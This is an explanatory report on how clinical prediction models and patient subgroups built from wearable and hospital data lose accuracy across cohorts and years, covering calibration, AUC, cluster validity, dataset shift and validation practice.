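# Do clinical machine-learning models and their patient subgroups hold up across cohorts and years? Evidence from wearable health data

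## What does it mean for a health model or a patient subgroup to be reliable?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses measurements of a person to estimate the probability that they have, or will develop, a health problem. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but report that very few models are in routine use. Researchers also sort patients into subgroups, often called subtypes or phenotypes, hoping that people who differ in their sleep, symptoms or blood tests will need different care.

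Researchers build a health model or a set of patient subgroups from a discovery cohort, a group of people they recruit and measure under one protocol in one period. A validation cohort is a group they did not use for building and on which they test the result. Reliability here means that the result still holds outside the discovery cohort, such as for next year's students or another hospital's patients.

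### From 28 nights to a risk and a subgroup

A hypothetical student at a US university wears a Fitbit through the spring of 2019. Her records could be in the public GLOBEM dataset (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *GLOBEM Dataset*), which holds phone and Fitbit data from four yearly cohorts of undergraduates at one university, 2018 to 2021. Each cohort was recorded for ten weeks in spring and regularly answered questionnaires about mood. *AttentiveGRUAE* (Soley, Patel and Taylor, 2025) used the sleep data to build a depression model and a set of subgroups. We can apply the same procedure to the student, using invented numbers for her.

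The procedure uses the 28 days that end with a depression questionnaire. Each day supplies six sleep summaries, among them the hours asleep, the efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep), the first bedtime and the first wake time. Part of her table might look like this:

| Night | Hours asleep | Efficiency | Bedtime | Wake time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 93% | 00:20 | 08:05 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 88% | 02:40 | 08:50 |
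| 3 (no data) | 5.4 | 88% | 02:40 | 08:50 |
| 28 | 6.0 | 90% | 01:50 | 08:30 |

If a student's watch was charging on night 3, the procedure fills the gap with the value from night 2. Soley and colleagues accept anyone with at least seven days of data in the window, so copied values can make up as much as three quarters of a student's table. The procedure then standardises each value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if the average is 6.9 hours of sleep and the standard deviation is 1.0, a night of 5.4 hours becomes -1.5. Both the average and the standard deviation come from the discovery cohort and stay fixed, so if a later cohort sleeps longer overall, its members will look like unusually long sleepers.

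That leaves 28 × 6 = 168 numbers. A neural network processes the nights in order and compresses them into a short list of numbers called an embedding. One part of the network uses the embedding to compute a probability, say 0.62, that the student will score above the depression cut-off. A clustering method compares her embedding with the other students' and puts her in a subgroup. Soley and colleagues describe two subgroups. One has shorter sleep, more variable bedtimes and more depression, and the other has longer, steadier sleep and less depression.

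Anyone can check the first product. At the end of the window, the student fills in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) and scores 16. Scores above 13 count as at least mild symptoms, so her outcome is yes. The weekly surveys instead use a four-question form, the PHQ-4, with a cut-off of 2. Both are screening questionnaires, and the PHQ-4 also covers anxiety, so "depression" in these studies is not equivalent to a doctor's diagnosis. One student's outcome cannot refute a probability of 0.62, but a few hundred outcomes can show that a model's probabilities are poor.

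Her subgroup assignment can't be checked this way, because no questionnaire at the end of the month will show whether she really belonged with the irregular sleepers. Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that truth in clustering depends on the context and the researcher's purpose. Similarly, *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) treats each method as an implicit definition of a cluster, and no definition as generally accepted.

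Soley and colleagues trained their network on the depression labels as well as the sleep data so that the embeddings would carry information about depression. We should therefore expect some difference in depression between the subgroups of the discovery cohort, so the higher rate in one subgroup does not provide the missing answer.

### How a computer forms subgroups

The simplest widely used method is k-means. The researcher picks the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the data. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes cluster. With centres at 5.5 and 7.5 hours of sleep, a student who averages 6.2 hours joins the first cluster. Each round lowers the total squared distance between people and their centres, but the final clusters can depend on where the centres started, so researchers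 usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest total. The clusters tend to be roughly round, and each person belongs to exactly one. Researchers can't choose K by minimising the total distance, because adding centres can keep lowering it until it reaches zero, when every person has their own centre. Instead, they often try several values of K and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score, explained below.

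A Gaussian mixture model assumes that the data came from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread, tilt and share of the population. The fitting alternates between computing the probability that each person came from each cloud and re-estimating the clouds with those probabilities as weights. Our student might belong to the irregular sleepers with probability 0.85 and to the steady ones with probability 0.15. Soley and colleagues chose the K with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, BIC = p ln(n) - 2 ln(L), where p is the number of parameters, n the number of people and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. With the 373 students of their discovery cohort, ln(n) is about 5.9, so each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3 to lower the BIC. In a mixture on six features, one more cloud adds 28 parameters, so it has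 to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 83.

This is a sensible guard against unnecessary components, but it doesn't show that the components are distinct groups. If K = 2 is selected, two bell curves describe the data better than one. A single skewed distribution, such as sleep durations with a long tail of short nights, can give that result even when there is no gap between two kinds of sleeper.

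### Scoring a prediction, scoring a clustering

The most common score for a prediction is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Suppose three students with depression have predicted risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it have 0.5 and 0.2. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of a student with depression and a student without it, failing only on 0.3 against 0.5. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

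AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it can be high even when the predicted probabilities are useless. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would make every woman appear to be at very low risk, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

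Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which such a division would destroy. Of 100 students with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should turn out to have depression. If 45 do, the model underestimates risk in that group, however well it ranks people. The ovarian model also underestimated risk, to a lesser degree, even without any tampering. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Statisticians summarise such errors with a calibration intercept and slope, but the basic check is to compare expected with observed cases.

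Balanced accuracy applies once someone has converted the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. It is the average of sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model does not flag). At a threshold of 10%, the ovarian model flagged 414 of 434 women with a malignant tumour and did not flag 296 of 460 with a benign one, so its sensitivity was 95%, its specificity 64% and its balanced accuracy 0.80. Averaging the two is useful when an outcome is rare. If 10 students in 100 have depression, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the chance level. However, balanced accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms fixed weights regardless of how much harm each does, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity are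 almost never equally important in medicine.

None of these scores works for a clustering without an outcome. The silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced, needs only the distances between people. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of her own cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b - a) / max(a, b).

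If our student is on average a = 1 unit from the others in her own cluster and b = 4 units from those in the other, her score is s = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and she fits her cluster well. With a = 2.0 and b = 2.2, her score is 0.09, which is borderline. With a = 3 and b = 2, it is -0.33, and she looks misplaced. The average of everyone's scores measures the clustering as a whole. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 is reasonable and one above 0.7 is strong.

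The rule of thumb deserves suspicion because data with no separate groups can still get a respectable score. Rousseeuw himself warned that clustering methods of this type "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like", and that seven identical points plus one distant outlier score an average of 0.88. If a large number of students have sleep durations spread evenly between five and nine hours, splitting them at seven hours gives an average silhouette of about 0.63.

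### Three ways for the data to change

A model learns from the joint distribution P(x, y) of a person's features x and outcome y, which describes, for example, how often each combination of sleep pattern and depression status occurs. Distribution shift is a difference in P(x, y) between the data used to build the model and the data it is applied to. It is temporal when it arises from the passage of time. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, 2025), a study of hospital records, distinguishes three forms by which part of the distribution changes.

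In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes. The pandemic caused a large shift of this kind. Xu and colleagues found that daily step counts in the 2020 and 2021 cohorts were nearly half those in the two earlier cohorts. If a student with few steps is as likely to have depression as before, the old model may still do well, though it must now make many predictions for low-step days, which were scarce in its discovery cohort.

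In prior shift, P(y), the frequency of each outcome, changes. This shift was small between the GLOBEM cohorts, where 47.4% of weekly questionnaire reports reached at least mild symptoms (±2.8 points across the years). The shift would be much larger if the same model were used in a workplace where 15% of people reach that level.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same features go with a different probability of the outcome. A day spent indoors may have been a sign of social withdrawal in 2018, but in April 2020 it often meant that someone was following stay-at-home rules. A change of questionnaire can have the same effect. The 2018 cohort did not fill in the PHQ-4, so Xu and colleagues substituted another questionnaire. A student with the same sleep data could in principle score above the cut-off on one and below the cut-off on the other.

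The three forms are less separate than they sound. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reserves covariate shift for problems where the features cause the outcome, and prior shift for those where the outcome causes the features. It treats medical diagnosis mostly as the second kind of problem, since diseases produce symptoms. Suppose that depression shortens sleep, so that 60% of students with depression are short sleepers, against 30% of the rest. If 40% of students have depression in one year, the chance that a short sleeper has it is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If only 20% have it the next year, the chance drops to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. The effect of depression on sleep is the same in both years, but a model that still outputs 57% is now badly calibrated. Its AUC stays the same because the distribution of sleep within each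 group has not changed, so an evaluation that reports only the AUC would miss the problem.

Nearly the opposite is true of patient subgroups, because ordinary clustering uses only the input features x. A change in their distribution, P(x), can therefore shift the clusters or make them disappear even if the relationship between sleep and depression stays the same.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

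Testing a model on the patients used to build it overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on trauma patients, fitting a model to predict death in hospital from four real predictors and ten noise variables. The model's AUC was 0.815 when they used all 20,207 patients. When they fitted models to small samples and tested each on its own sample, the AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

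Internal validation removes this overestimate by testing on held-out data from the same source, for instance a fifth of the 2018 and 2019 students, set aside before building the model. It doesn't test how the model performs on 2020 data. Temporal validation uses later data from the same institution, and external validation uses data from another institution or population, such as Fitbit wearers at a different university. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) makes the same distinctions, but usage varies. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) counts temporal validation as a kind of external validation, and Soley and colleagues call their test on the 2020 and 2021 GLOBEM cohorts external, although the students attended the same university. Some were also the same students, since GLOBEM's 705 yearly participations come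 from 497 people.

The term "validation data" can also mislead. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) note in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging prediction studies, that in medicine it usually means data kept for evaluating a finished model, while computer scientists typically use it for data that help tune a model. A good score on tuning data is much weaker evidence that a model is reliable than a good score on data kept for evaluation.

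All three kinds of validation test a prediction model by comparing its predicted risks with observed outcomes. It is less clear what to compare for subgroups. Many papers report the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two clusterings of the same people agree, but a new cohort consists largely of different people.

Reliability involves three separate questions. Does the prediction still work in later years and other places? Do the same subgroups recur in different people? Are the subgroups useful, meaning that knowing a patient's subgroup would help a clinician make better decisions? A yes to one is weak evidence for the others. For example, short and long sleepers might well turn up in every cohort without giving doctors any reason to treat them differently.

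## What changes in wearable data from one year or institution to the next?

The data a wearable dataset holds for each day depend not only on what the person did but also on the sensor, the software that classifies movement as "sleep" or "exercise", the hours of wear and how researchers fill gaps. The outcome label depends on a questionnaire. Any of these can differ between cohorts, and several often differ at once, which makes it hard to trace a model's failure to one cause.

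### Four springs at one university

The public GLOBEM dataset illustrates the problem well because Xu and colleagues kept so much constant. They recruited at the same university every spring and invited earlier participants to return, so the 705 person-years come from 497 people. They handed out the Fitbits, and a phone app logged location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than two weekly surveys or lacked more than 75% of the sensor data.

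| Cohort | Spring | People | Women | Fitbit model | Weekly depression label | At least mild symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 2018 | 155 | 69% | Flex2 | substitute | 45.5% |
| DS2 | 2019 | 218 | 51% | Flex2 | PHQ-4 | 52.1% |
| DS3 | 2020 | 137 | 55% | Inspire2 | PHQ-4 | 46.9% |
| DS4 | 2021 | 195 | 63% | Inspire2 | PHQ-4 | 45.0% |

The Fitbit model changed between the second and third cohorts, just as the pandemic began. Differences between the two earlier cohorts and the two later ones could therefore reflect the new device, the lockdown, or both. Xu and colleagues compared the two models and found no significant difference in tracking accuracy, so the device is an unlikely explanation for a fall of nearly half in daily steps. It is harder to rule out the device as the cause of a 5% or 10% difference.

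Other multi-year studies have the same problem. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three yearly cohorts of students at a Korean university, from 2020 to 2022. The researchers cut the daily mood prompts from 15 to 12 and then 10, added keystroke sensing in the second year, and left out the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form, in the third. They warn that a model's accuracy on a held-out year reflects all such differences together and does not isolate the effect of time.

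### Devices and their software

A manufacturer can change a wearable's measurements even when the wearer's behavior stays the same. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) compared the week before and the week after each major software upgrade in 250 Canadian users. Recorded daily exercise minutes did not change after the upgrade from watchOS 5 to 6, fell by 8% from 6 to 7, rose by 13% from 7 to 8, and fell by 9% from 8 to 9.

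As a control, the researchers compared the two weeks before each upgrade, when the software stayed the same. Exercise had risen by 10% just before the upgrade from 6 to 7, so part of the fall that followed may have been a return to normal. The 13% rise is stronger evidence of a software effect, because exercise was flat in its control weeks and the watch's estimate of active calories did not change after the upgrade. That estimate would probably have risen if people had really exercised more. Switching to a new watch had no measurable effect, but this result combines 97 switches between various models, and opposite effects could have cancelled out.

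Users installed each major version within about a month of its release, on average, so much of a cohort switches versions at around the same time every autumn. The three effects multiply to 0.92 × 1.13 × 0.91 = 0.95, so a study that compared only the first and last versions would find a drop of about 5%, while one that compared neighbouring years could find a jump of 13%.

An upgrade like this causes covariate shift because the distribution of recorded exercise changes. It also causes concept shift, which is easier to overlook. Once the watch records 13% more, a recorded 30 minutes corresponds to about 26.5 minutes on the old scale. A model trained on data from before the upgrade will assign the risk that used to go with 30 minutes, although the wearer resembles people who used to record 26.5.

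Sleep data are especially vulnerable to changes in scoring because a wrist device has to infer sleep. Walch and Chee (2025), in *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices*, note that methods based only on movement mistake quiet wakefulness, such as lying in bed with a phone, for sleep. Recent Fitbits also use heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. According to *Capturing Real-World Habitual Sleep Patterns With a Novel User-Centric Algorithm*, they distinguish sleep from waking more accurately than clinical trackers that rely on movement. But even an improvement in scoring can make an existing model less accurate. If an old tracker counted half an hour of scrolling in bed as sleep and its successor does not, recorded sleep on each such night falls by half a standard deviation, using the one-hour standard deviation from the earlier student example.

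Researchers may not know that a device's software has changed. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior*, a validation of the Fitbit Inspire 3, notes that manufacturers often update algorithms without notice, and limits its findings to the firmware of October 2022 to March 2023. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) recommends that researchers record device and software versions and decide in advance when to repeat a validation.

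Wearable data can also change after it is recorded. Beiwe's blog post *exporting the same data from a wearable twice* compares two exports of one volunteer's Apple Watch heart rate variability over the same 640 days, the first from September 2020 and the second from April 2021. The averages were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance was 1240 in the first export and 572 in the second, and the daily values had a correlation of only 0.67. The post presents this as an example of changing proprietary algorithms. One volunteer and one export app can't show how common the problem is, but the discrepancy is reason enough for researchers to keep the download date along with the recording date.

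### Who enrols and who keeps wearing the device

Successive cohorts can differ considerably even when the same team recruits them. In *Longitudinal Multimodal Sensing of Physical Activity and Well-Being in Older Adults*, Di Martino, Campana and colleagues (2026) ran an exercise programme for three successive groups. Women made up 40% of the first group, 59% of the second and 73% of the third. The second group had 29 people, including 13 from the first group whom the researchers kept because they had taken part so reliably. The people in the third group were all newcomers. This selection alone could explain a drop in wear time between the second and third groups.

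Differences between institutions are usually larger than differences between years. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, analysed GLOBEM and Digital Wellbeing, a US study of 7,497 adults. The average age was 19 in GLOBEM and 44 in Digital Wellbeing, and 57% of GLOBEM participants were Asian, compared with 3% in Digital Wellbeing. The two studies also used different depression questionnaires.

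Recruitment can also change within one programme. All of Us, a large US health study, began accepting data from participants' own Fitbits in 2019. It later gave some participants a free Charge 4 or Versa 3, as *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* describes. Free devices can bring in people who would not have bought one, and they also change the mix of Fitbit models.

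People also stop wearing their devices over time. In *Predicting Engagement Patterns With Connected Wearable Devices in a Health System*, Clark, Gresham and colleagues followed 8,616 patients in Los Angeles who had linked a wearable or phone to their medical records. After a year, 68% were still connected. The true share is probably lower, because the analysis excluded patients with less than seven days of data. Patients aged 18 to 34 and those who took fewer than 5,000 steps a day were more likely to disconnect early.

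Average step counts can rise because less active people drop out at a higher rate. For example, if 50 people walk 4,000 steps a day and another 50 walk 8,000, the average is 6,000. If everyone keeps walking the same amount, but only 28 of the less active and 40 of the more active remain after a year, the average rises to about 6,350.

Data requirements similarly affect which patients are included. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* required at least seven days with 20 hours of Fitbit data, and 82 of 172 patients qualified. They were younger than the rest (average age 47 vs. 51) and less often Hispanic (37% vs. 55%). Two hospitals with identical patients but different data requirements would therefore have different cohorts.

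Participants who stay in a study can wear their devices less over time. In *Risk Factors for COVID-19 in College Students*, a 90-day study from autumn 2020, average Fitbit wear fell from 16.1 hours a day in the first month to 13.5 in the last. It was also lower in students who reported having covid-19. A Fitbit counts no steps when it isn't worn, so an ill student can look inactive because she took it off. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), who studied wear time in 11,901 All of Us participants, note that researchers lack a comprehensive framework for dealing with such biases.

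The kind of shift depends on why people drop out. If inactive people drop out regardless of their mood, this causes covariate shift. If students with depression drop out because of it, depression becomes rarer among those who remain, which is prior shift. Xu and colleagues list this second possibility among the biases of GLOBEM, since students with severe symptoms may stop answering surveys or even charging their phones.

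### Behaviour and season

Behaviour changes even within an ordinary school year. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) estimates that students' daily steps fell 6%, from 11,455 in week 1 to 10,777 in week 33. Sleep efficiency fell from 88.1% to 87.5%, and students took a minute longer to fall asleep. Shorter wear time could explain some of the drop in steps. These changes are small, but a model trained on autumn data and tested on spring data would encounter them every year. GLOBEM avoids this problem because its data were always recorded in spring.

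The lockdown produced a far larger covariate shift. GLOBEM students in the two later cohorts walked about half as much, visited fewer places, spent more time on their phones and had longer calls. The 2020 cohort also slept slightly longer. In 2021, distance travelled was close to its pre-lockdown level, but step counts were still much lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that students were getting around by means other than walking. That is plausible, but the phone measured distance and the Fitbit measured steps, so the new Fitbit could also have contributed to the gap.

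### Gaps in the data and how researchers fill them

In GLOBEM, about 15% of values are missing for many location features, 29% for steps and 35% for sleep. For calls, 52% to 76% are missing, mostly because those features are empty on days without a call, so a missing value is often real information about the student's day. Across all 5,508 features that Kim and colleagues loaded, 54.6% of values were missing, compared with 3.0% in Digital Wellbeing.

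Kim and colleagues removed GLOBEM features with more than 70% of values missing and filled the other gaps with the median of the same yearly cohort. This common approach can create false differences between cohorts. Suppose sleep duration has a standard deviation of one hour in two cohorts, with 35% of nights missing at random in the first and 10% in the second. If the median is close to the mean, filling the gaps shrinks the standard deviation to √0.65 = 0.81 hours in the first cohort and 0.95 hours in the second. Students in the first cohort would then seem to sleep more regularly, even though sleep varied equally in both.

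This matters because irregular sleep is one of the signals researchers look for. Variable bedtimes helped define one of Soley and colleagues' two subgroups. In GLOBEM, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.126 between variability in the time of falling asleep and depression scores, which is weak enough to be easily distorted.

Imputation therefore creates its own covariate shift, and it can add concept shift if the gaps carry information about the outcome. For example, Hurwitz (2025) proposes using patterns of wear time to help detect postpartum depression. A model trained on such patterns would lose that information, or use it incorrectly, if a later team filled the gaps differently.

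### The questionnaire behind the label

A model can also fail because the label it has to predict has changed. In 2018, Xu and colleagues' weekly survey included PANAS, a questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, but not yet the PHQ-4. They therefore used the 2019 cohort, which had answered both, to train a decision tree that estimates the PHQ-4 label from two PANAS items, and then applied it to the 2018 cohort. The tree labels a student as not depressed if she rates her distress below 2 and her nervousness below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

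In cross-validation on the 2019 data, the rule agreed with the real PHQ-4 label 74.5% of the time. If it works equally well in 2018, about a quarter of that cohort's weekly labels differ from what the PHQ-4 would have given. The substitute therefore causes concept shift, and even a model that predicted the PHQ-4 perfectly would seem to be wrong on about a quarter of the 2018 labels.

There was probably some real prior shift between 2018 and 2019, though the substitute may also have contributed to the difference in depression rates (45.5% in 2018, against 52.1% in 2019). The share of students above the cut-off on the end-of-term BDI-II, which both cohorts filled in, rose by a similar amount, from 35.4% to 42.9%.

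Like the depression measure, the anxiety measure changed between cohorts. The 2018 cohort answered the "state" version of an anxiety questionnaire, about how people feel at the moment, and later cohorts answered the "trait" version, about how they generally feel. A model trained on one version and tested on the other would be predicting a different outcome with the same name.

### Guessing the cohort from a day of data

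Xu and colleagues measured how different the four cohorts are overall with a test called "name the dataset", a form of domain classification. The task is to predict which cohort a day of data came from, regardless of depression.

They labeled each day of each student's data with its cohort, DS1 to DS4. They then set aside 20% of the users for testing and trained a random forest on some of the others. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student took fewer than 6,000 steps that day, to predict the day's cohort. The forest combines the trees' predictions. They deliberately kept this one small, with ten trees that each used at most three questions to classify a day. Finally, they measured how often the forest predicted the right cohort for the test users.

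The classifier's accuracy at naming the cohort was 62.3% after training on 1 user, 84.2% after 10 and 91.1% after 100. (One user presumably means one per cohort, since a classifier can't learn to name a cohort it has never seen.) Always answering DS2, the largest cohort, would be right about 31% of the time.

The pandemic and the new Fitbit can't fully explain the forest's 91.1% accuracy. A classifier that perfectly separated the first two years from the last two, but couldn't tell apart the years within each pair, would do best by always choosing the larger cohort in the pair. It would be right for (218 + 195)/705, or 59%, of students. The forest must therefore also have separated 2018 from 2019 and 2020 from 2021, although students within each pair of years wore the same Fitbit model and were on the same side of the first lockdown. It is unclear from the score whether behaviour, recruitment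 or data processing made the difference.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test after normalising each person's data. They subtracted the person's median from each value and divided the result by the distance between that person's 5th and 95th percentiles. For a student with a median of 10,000 steps and percentiles of 4,000 and 16,000, a day of 7,000 steps becomes (7,000 − 10,000)/12,000 = −0.25. If the lockdown halves all her step counts, her median falls to 5,000 and the distance between her percentiles to 6,000. The same day, now 3,500 steps, still becomes −0.25, so the normalised data don't show the drop.

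Normalisation reduced the differences between cohorts, especially for DS1 and DS4, but the forest could still distinguish them. Rescaling each feature separately can't remove changes in the shape of its distribution or in how features relate to each other, for example if students who used to walk less on weekends start walking equally little every day. Normalisation also gives every student a median sleep of zero, which would hide a subgroup of people who consistently sleep less than others.

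In a companion test, Xu and colleagues trained a larger forest to identify the person. They treated each of the 705 person-years as a class and split each person's days into training and test days. With 1, 10 and 50 training days per person, the forest picked the right class 7.7%, 26.2% and 46.3% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random guessing. Normalisation made little difference here. Since individuals are so distinctive, two cohorts of different people would probably differ somewhat even if nothing else had changed. Turnover explains less of the difference in the later GLOBEM cohorts, where 70 of the 137 students in 2020 and 115 of the 195 in 2021 had taken part before.

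### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

The domain classifier's score of 91.1% doesn't establish why depression models built on some GLOBEM cohorts perform close to chance on others. A domain classifier can use any feature that differs between cohorts, including ones the depression model doesn't use. For example, if step counts halved from one cohort to the next, the cohorts would be easy to tell apart, but the predictions of a depression model that uses only sleep data wouldn't change.

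Even a shift in a feature that the model uses can be harmless. Suppose that 60% of short sleepers and 30% of other students have depression, and that a model has learned these two risks correctly. If the share of students who are short sleepers rises from 20% one year to 50% the next, the overall rate of depression rises from 36% to 45%. The model's predictions are still correct for both groups, because the link between sleep and depression has not changed.

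Xu and colleagues found features whose correlation with depression reversed between the two earlier cohorts and the two later ones. Frequent morning phone use was associated with more depression before the pandemic and with less after it began. They suggest that phones had become necessary for daily routines, so low use became a sign of lost interest in those routines. Because they searched many features for such reversals, any single one deserves some caution, although each correlation had to have the same direction in both years of each pair.

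An invented example shows how such a reversal could escape notice. Suppose half of all students are frequent morning phone users in both years. In the first year, 60% of them have depression, against 40% of the other students, and in the second year the two figures swap. A model that ranks students by morning phone use has an AUC of 0.6 in the first year and 0.4 in the second, which is worse than guessing. But a domain classifier with access to phone use could do no better than chance at telling the years apart, because the share of frequent users is the same. An alarm based on the overall rate of depression would not go off either, because that rate is 50% in both years.

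Detecting a change in the link between phone use and depression requires data that pair each student's phone use with her own questionnaire, and a weak link requires many such pairs. The strongest links with depression that kept the same direction in all four GLOBEM cohorts were short sleep and frequent phone unlocking at night, but their correlations were only a little above 0.1 in size. The standard error of a correlation that small is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of independent people, which gives about 0.085 for the 137 students of DS3. A correlation of 0.1 could therefore fall to zero in a new cohort of that size, and the difference would be barely larger than the standard error.

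## How much accuracy do clinical models lose in later years and in other hospitals?

Hospital and insurance databases contain far more people than wearable studies, so they can reveal losses too small to distinguish from noise in a cohort of 137 students. In most of the studies below, a model's AUC falls by 0 to 0.07 when researchers test it in later years or in other places. Calibration often worsens more, sometimes even when the AUC barely changes.

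### Nine years of intensive care

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark. It divided the adult intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Each period had 9,000 to 10,300 patients. Neural networks used data from before admission and the first four hours afterwards to predict four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within a week.

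Guo and colleagues trained networks on patients from 2008–2010 and compared them with networks trained on patients from each later period. The largest drop in AUC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. Predictions of long stays also became noticeably worse, while those of death and ventilation were more stable.

The reported 95% interval for the sepsis drop, 0.080 to 0.101, looks too narrow. The 2017–2019 test set held 15% of 7,161 patients, and 10.6% of patients developed sepsis, so the test set had about 114 sepsis cases. The interval probably reflects differences between the 20 networks trained for each comparison more than chance variation in which patients were in the test set.

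The study illustrates what the drop would mean on a ward with 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm that sounds at a predicted risk of 10%. From the old model's 2008–2010 results, staff would expect it to miss 4 of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms. At its actual 2017–2019 accuracy, it would miss 5 and raise 32 false alarms. A model trained on all the data from 2008 to 2016 would miss 3 and raise 29.

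Across the four outcomes, training on data from 2008–2016 raised the AUC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049 compared with training on data from 2008–2010 alone. The AUC was still up to 0.071 lower than with training on 2017–2019 patients, but no hospital could have trained such a model in 2017 because most of those patients had not arrived yet.

### Training methods that look for stable patterns

Standard training minimises the average error over all patients, regardless of their year of admission. Domain generalisation methods use the year to find patterns that work in every past period, on the assumption that they will also work in the next one. If a blood test predicts sepsis equally well in all three past periods, but a billing code predicts it well only in 2008–2010, the model should rely on the blood test.

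Guo and colleagues tried several versions of this idea. Invariant risk minimisation searches for a representation of patients for which the same final classifier is best in every period. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to the period with the largest errors, so that a model can't achieve a good average while performing poorly in one period. Distribution-matching methods train the network to produce patient representations with similar distributions across periods. In the adversarial variant, a second network learns to predict a patient's period from the representation, much like the "name the dataset" test on GLOBEM, and the main network learns to make that prediction fail.

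Unsupervised domain adaptation methods also use data from the target period. Guo and colleagues gave them the measurements, but not the outcomes, of between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. This is realistic because a hospital has its new patients' measurements before it knows their outcomes.

Neither approach helped much. Some models did slightly better than standard training on the same 2008–2016 data, and others slightly worse. In the example of 100 patients, the adversarial method would miss 3 cases of sepsis, as standard training would, and raise 28 false alarms instead of 29. Each method has a setting for how strongly it influences training. Tuning tended to select values so low that the method had little effect, but stronger settings didn't help either.

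Matching the distribution of a network's internal score across periods is the wrong goal when the frequency of the outcome changes. If the score perfectly separates patients with sepsis from those without, and 12 of 100 patients have sepsis in one period but 6 of 100 in the next, then the score should be high for 12 patients in the first period and 6 in the second. A method that forces the two distributions to be identical has to give at least 6 of the 200 patients a misleading score. The search for invariant patterns is limited because three past periods offer little evidence about which patterns will last. For example, a coding system can stay the same in all three and change in the fourth.

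### When the records change

The MIMIC-IV data span the hospital's switch from the ICD-9 to the ICD-10 coding system, which expanded the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro trained models to predict in-hospital death on each year's data from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on all twelve years. The data covered 239,246 admissions, and the main inputs were broad categories of diagnoses and procedures. Models did best when the training year and the test year fell on the same side of the switch. The death rate was stable at around 3%, so prior shift (a change in how common the outcome is) does not explain why models did worse across the switch.

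The break was also visible without using any model or outcome data. Fernández-Narro estimated the distribution of the inputs in each year, calculated how much each pair of years differed, and drew a map that placed similar years close together. The years formed two groups, before and after the coding change, and the models' results formed nearly the same two groups. A hospital could draw such a map as soon as new data arrive and retest its models if a gap appears.

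The evidence that the map predicts performance is weaker than the p-values (mostly 0.02 or 0.03) suggest. The test treats twelve consecutive years as independent, so any two quantities that each changed once, at about the same time, could produce similarly low p-values. The timing is also uncertain by a year in either direction, because MIMIC-IV doesn't include the exact year of admission.

A change in how results are coded can make a correct prediction count as an error. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) found an example in data from an insurer whose members live mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. One outcome the models predicted was a low estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a sign of kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories largely switched to a new eGFR formula, whose results were recorded under a different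 code. A model from 2017 could correctly predict a patient's low eGFR in 2018 and be scored as wrong because the result was no longer under the old code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six eGFR codes into one outcome, models from 2017 and 2018 both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data, so the link between patients' histories and their kidney function had hardly changed.

### A small average loss can hide a large one

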